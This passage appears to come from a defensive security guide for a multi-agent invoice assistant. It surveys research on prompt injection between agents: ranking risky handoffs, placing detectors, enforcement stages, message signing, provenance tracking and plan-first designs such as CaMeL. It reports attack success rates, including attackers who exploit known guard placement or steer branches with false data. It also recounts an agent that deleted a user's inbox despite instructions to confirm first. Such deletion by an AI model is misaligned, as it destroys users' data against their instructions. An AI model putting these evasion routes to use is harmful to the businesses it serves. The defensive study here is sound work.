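MESA(e) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8

where each r is the handoff's rank on one measure, scaled from 0 to 1 so that a higher value means more risk. Six measures come from the shape of the graph, such as how many of the shortest routes use the handoff and whether another route exists. The other two come from harmless trial runs. The researchers remove the handoff, or replace its messages with empty filler, and count how many tasks then fail.

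To test the ranking, they replaced the messages on one handoff at a time with false information and recorded how often a correct result became wrong. In a customer-service task, five agents with different records decided on refunds and repairs. On average, correct results became wrong about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain and about 10% when all of them could exchange messages. In a debate task where every agent had the same question, no arrangement averaged more than about 7%.

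The agents' access to other evidence probably explains much of this. In the chain, a supervisor that receives a false report may have nothing to compare it with. Giving N7 its own copy of the purchase order would supply that evidence without connecting every stage to every other. The result doesn't justify adding all those connections, because Hagag and colleagues found that the riskiest arrangement varied by task, and the connections would also let a supplier's text reach more stages.

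Damage was also uneven within each system. In customer service, the most damaging 20% of handoffs accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Li and colleagues then placed a detector on some handoffs. It compared each message with the receiver's other evidence and replaced unsupported claims with a neutral placeholder.

| Handoffs with a detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
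| Top 20% in MESA's ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding a fifth of the handoffs was nearly as effective as guarding all of them, but neither arrangement prevented more than about a third of the attacks. Good placement couldn't make up for a weak detector. The targeted detectors also reduced accuracy more than the randomly placed ones, probably because a false alarm does more damage on a handoff that the work depends on.

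Attackers can exploit a fixed placement of guards. In three sparsely connected arrangements, the defender guarded two handoffs and the attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew the ranking succeeded 9.2% of the time, and one who knew which handoffs had guards succeeded 58.3% of the time. Choosing the two guarded handoffs at random from the top four before each run lowered the second attacker's success rate to 47.8% but raised the first attacker's to 12.8%. The company should keep its own ranking confidential, although secrecy alone is weak protection.

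The ranking measures how much harm a corrupted handoff would do, not how easily an outsider could corrupt it. Internal handoffs were often the most damaging, and attacks on them succeeded about 70% of the time in one arrangement, but the attacker needed control of an internal agent or connection. Attacks on handoffs that an outsider could reach more easily succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to reachable handoffs, MESA's placement reduced the success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub arrangement and made little difference in several others. The analyst should therefore use the ranking together with the traced attack paths. The experiments used small open models, so the percentages won't carry over to the invoice assistant, but the company could calculate its own ranking from ordinary invoices.

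### A check before every stage

Another approach is to check everything. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECLAW-R*, added safety checks to OpenClaw under a simple rule: an enforcement stage must precede every functional stage, and the functional stage can run only if the enforcement stage authorises it. For every functional stage n_f there must be an enforcement stage n_e such that

(n_e, n_f) ∈ E

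where E is the set of edges. The enforcement stage can allow an action, block it, change it or refer it to a person. For example, a check for personal data might sit between a stage that summarises a file and one that emails the summary.

The order matters because a check that runs after an email has gone out can only report the damage. The rule also covers branches that developers forget to check. If they add a currency converter to the invoice assistant, it can't run until someone has written a check for it. Instructions in a prompt don't guarantee that a check will happen. In one case described in the paper, a user had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it deleted the user's inbox anyway.

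SafeClaw-R correctly classified 95.2% of 2,000 Google Workspace test cases, compared with 61.6% for a filter that matched text patterns. This accuracy figure counts both missed attacks and false alarms as errors, so it isn't the share of attacks that SafeClaw-R would stop. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless cases and tended to refer uncertain cases to a person. In separate tests, it detected 97.8% of malicious patterns in third-party skills and made no errors on 2,020 code execution cases.

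Putting a check before every stage may add work where it doesn't help. N2 can only choose a label from a list, so a model-based check in front of it would add little protection beyond a safe default branch. Eight checks would also double the number of stages to sixteen and multiply the false alarms. If each check had an independent 3.4% false-alarm rate, 24% of harmless invoices would trigger at least one.

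However, relying on a single check is also risky, and an attack may leave signs in several places. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran 328 test cases on each of 20 combinations of agent software and model, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 4,461 of the 6,560 runs were unsafe. They mapped the evidence in each unsafe run to seven checkpoints, such as reading the input, judging its source, planning, using a tool and delivering the result. Evidence appeared at two or more checkpoints in 97.74% of the unsafe runs, and at three or more in 86.73%.

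This suggests that a second check would often have something to find, though it doesn't show that the check would have found it in time. The researchers assigned the checkpoints after each run, when they already knew the attack, and nobody independent validated the assignments. Some checkpoints may also provide much clearer evidence than others.

Checking only the final result can miss unsafe runs. Agents completed the user's task in 97% of the unsafe runs, and 818 unsafe runs had no evidence at the delivery checkpoint. An employee who saw only the invoice assistant's correct payment and polite reply could therefore miss a false note in memory. Results also varied by route, with covertly embedded instructions succeeding in about 99% of the runs that counted when they came from an add-on skill and 47% when they came from a tool service. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) likewise finds that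 the same text can succeed in one position and fail in another, so the company should test each guard where it will run.

### Signatures and records of origin

A signature lets N8 verify that an approval came from N7 and that nobody changed it on the way. This prevents impersonation between stages, which is only part of the problem. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested signing and three other controls in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. The table gives the success rate for each kind of attack.

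| Control | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordinator's decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checking text as it enters or leaves an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limiting each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detecting unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
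| All four controls | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each control had little effect on at least one kind of attack. Signing didn't reduce attacks through tool results, because an agent reads the hostile text before it writes and signs its own message. Limiting tools stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool but didn't reduce attacks through messages. In a pipeline like the invoice assistant, where hostile text mostly arrives through documents and pages, signing would be the wrong control to add first.

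The paper also doesn't fully explain the drop from 31% to 2.8%. In one of its attacks, an agent that has already accepted a hostile instruction includes it in its output, which would carry a valid signature. The result may depend on how the researchers delivered the attacks or on the accompanying record of origin. The figures also warrant caution because the paper used 50 texts per attack and three models from 2024, and reported the highest rate among those models. In addition, it reports an overall rate of 4.2% with all four controls, but its own category figures average about 3.2%.

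Ouyang and Hou add the missing history to an agent's notes by recording which earlier entries influenced each new one and giving every link a strength between 0 and 1. If a chain of sufficiently strong links leads back to an outside source, the new entry inherits an untrusted label. The agent can still read the entry, but a gate blocks any sensitive action that relies on it. This is less drastic than Leong's approach of removing memory recall.

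The threshold for a strong link is hard to set. If it is too high, an outside source drops out of the history after a few summaries. In one simulation, a threshold of 0.30 was low enough to keep the source after one rewriting, but keeping it after five required 0.10 or less. A very low threshold would eventually mark almost every note as untrusted, since most of N6's notes are at least slightly influenced by a supplier. The design also needs another model, or access to the first model's internals, to estimate how much one entry influenced another.

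In a small test on banking tasks, a deliberately vulnerable agent carried out the attack in all six cases, both without a defence and with signatures alone. With the record of influences and the gate, it carried out none. When the same tests used a standard attack on a stronger setup, the attack succeeded in only one of six cases even without a defence, so they provide little evidence of how much the design adds to a careful model.

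### Planning before reading

N4 reads the supplier's invoice before deciding what to do, so the supplier can influence the decision. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent fixes the steps before it reads anything from outside, so hostile text can affect the values that pass through the plan but can't add a step.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a privileged model that turns the user's request into a Python program specifying which tools to call and in what order, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the quarantined model has no access to tools, and that an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

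For the invoice assistant, a simplified program could look like this:

```
invoice = extract(email, fields=[order_number, amount])
order   = purchase_system.find(invoice.order_number)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    pay(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
else:
    ask_employee(invoice, order)
```

The quarantined model performs `extract`, and the rest is ordinary code. A policy would restrict `pay` to accounts from the company's own records. If the email includes an instruction to skip the purchase system, the program has no step that could carry it out, and it never uses a new account number from the email.

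A supplier could still use false data to make the program pay a different open order early, by quoting that order's number. False data can also steer the program into the wrong branch, as it can at N2. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that operate a computer. In the program above, the `else` branch is safe because it leads to an employee, but a branch that paid the invoiced amount whenever the purchase system was unavailable would be unsafe.

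Another design would catch a dropped check before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) adds a step that tests the plan, a CaMeL program, against rules about the order of events. For example, a company could require a purchase-order comparison before any payment. If the plan breaks the rule, the checker returns a sequence of steps that shows how, and the model can repair the plan.

Current figures show strong security but differ on its drawbacks. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks, such as banking and travel bookings, while attackers plant text in what the agents read. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested three defences on the same 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks.

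| System | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |

SecureClaw's developers produced these figures and had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to run them, which may have put both at a disadvantage. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a modest loss of usefulness and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. A company can't assume either view holds for its own tasks.

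The choice of planner makes a large difference. In the study of branch steering, a plan-first system called COBRA completed 36.8% of 361 computer tasks when GPT-5 made the plans and a small model handled the screen. The small model alone, working in the usual step-by-step way, completed 23.5%. This comparison doesn't rule out that planning first lowers the completion rate, because the plan-first system also had a much stronger model.

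The invoice assistant is a good candidate for this design because it does the same job every time. Developers could write the program once, so no model would need to plan ordinary payments, and unusual invoices would go to an employee. A general assistant would lose more capability because it has to decide its next search from the last page it read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for isolation in general, which works but limits an agent's ability to combine information from several sources.

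### What the checks cost

A light check can add little delay. In Paul and Nandy's system, signing took 3 milliseconds per message and the boundary check took 12. With 15 messages, this added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second run, or 4.7%. A check that calls a large model would usually take longer, and a referral to an employee could take a day.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than delay. Paul and Nandy's boundary check wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text, and SafeClaw-R's false alarm rate was 3.4%. At those rates, a company with 1,000 genuine invoices a month would have 23 or 34 extra cases to review if each invoice passed through one check. Employees who see mostly false alarms may start approving flagged invoices without reading them.

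Enforcement can also make the system less useful without raising an alarm. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits, enforced outside the model, on what one agent can delegate to another. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points, even though the test simulated a person who approved some of the blocked actions. The company should run last month's genuine invoices through any new control and count how many no longer reach payment.

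A model-based check adds another stage that reads hostile text, so it needs its own worksheet rows. The analyst should ask who writes its input and what happens when it fails. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), having the model review its own behaviour reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo tasks from 50.7% to 2.5% with GPT-5.5, but only from 76.8% to 47.3% with Grok-4. Grok-4's reviews of banking and travel tasks rarely contained a verdict that the software could read. If N8 receives an unreadable verdict, it should hold the payment.

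Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten many published filters, so the company shouldn't let a payment depend on a filter alone. Ordinary code that compares an account number with the company's records is harder to manipulate because it doesn't interpret prose. It can still have bugs, and it catches only the mismatches its developers thought to check for.

For the invoice assistant, the company could reasonably start by restricting N8 to accounts on file, then add the purchase-order comparison, and then move N6 after the review. None of these changes requires another model. The company could then label the origin of notes and use the marker tests to decide whether a filter at N1 or N5 would add enough protection to justify its false alarms.

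### When to redraw the map

Any change to what the assistant reads, what it can do or how its stages exchange text can create a new route. Examples include a new document source, a shared mailbox, a wider bank permission or a branch that handles failed portal lookups. The analyst should redraw the affected part of the map before the change goes live. For a tool from an outside provider, the company could store an approved copy of the tool's description and stop using the tool if the description changes.

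A new model or a revised prompt may make the old test results useless even if every edge in the graph stays the same. The analyst can keep the graph but should repeat the marker tests and the ranking of handoffs. Li and colleagues recommend refreshing MESA's ranking after any change to an individual component. The false-alarm tests also need repeating, because a model that writes differently may trigger a filter that worked well with the old one.

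Some changes show up only in use. If the logs contain an edge that isn't on the map, or employees start approving a kind of payment the design didn't cover, the analyst should find out why and trace the paths again from that point. After an attack or a near miss, the updated map should include the route the text took and any memory entries it left behind.
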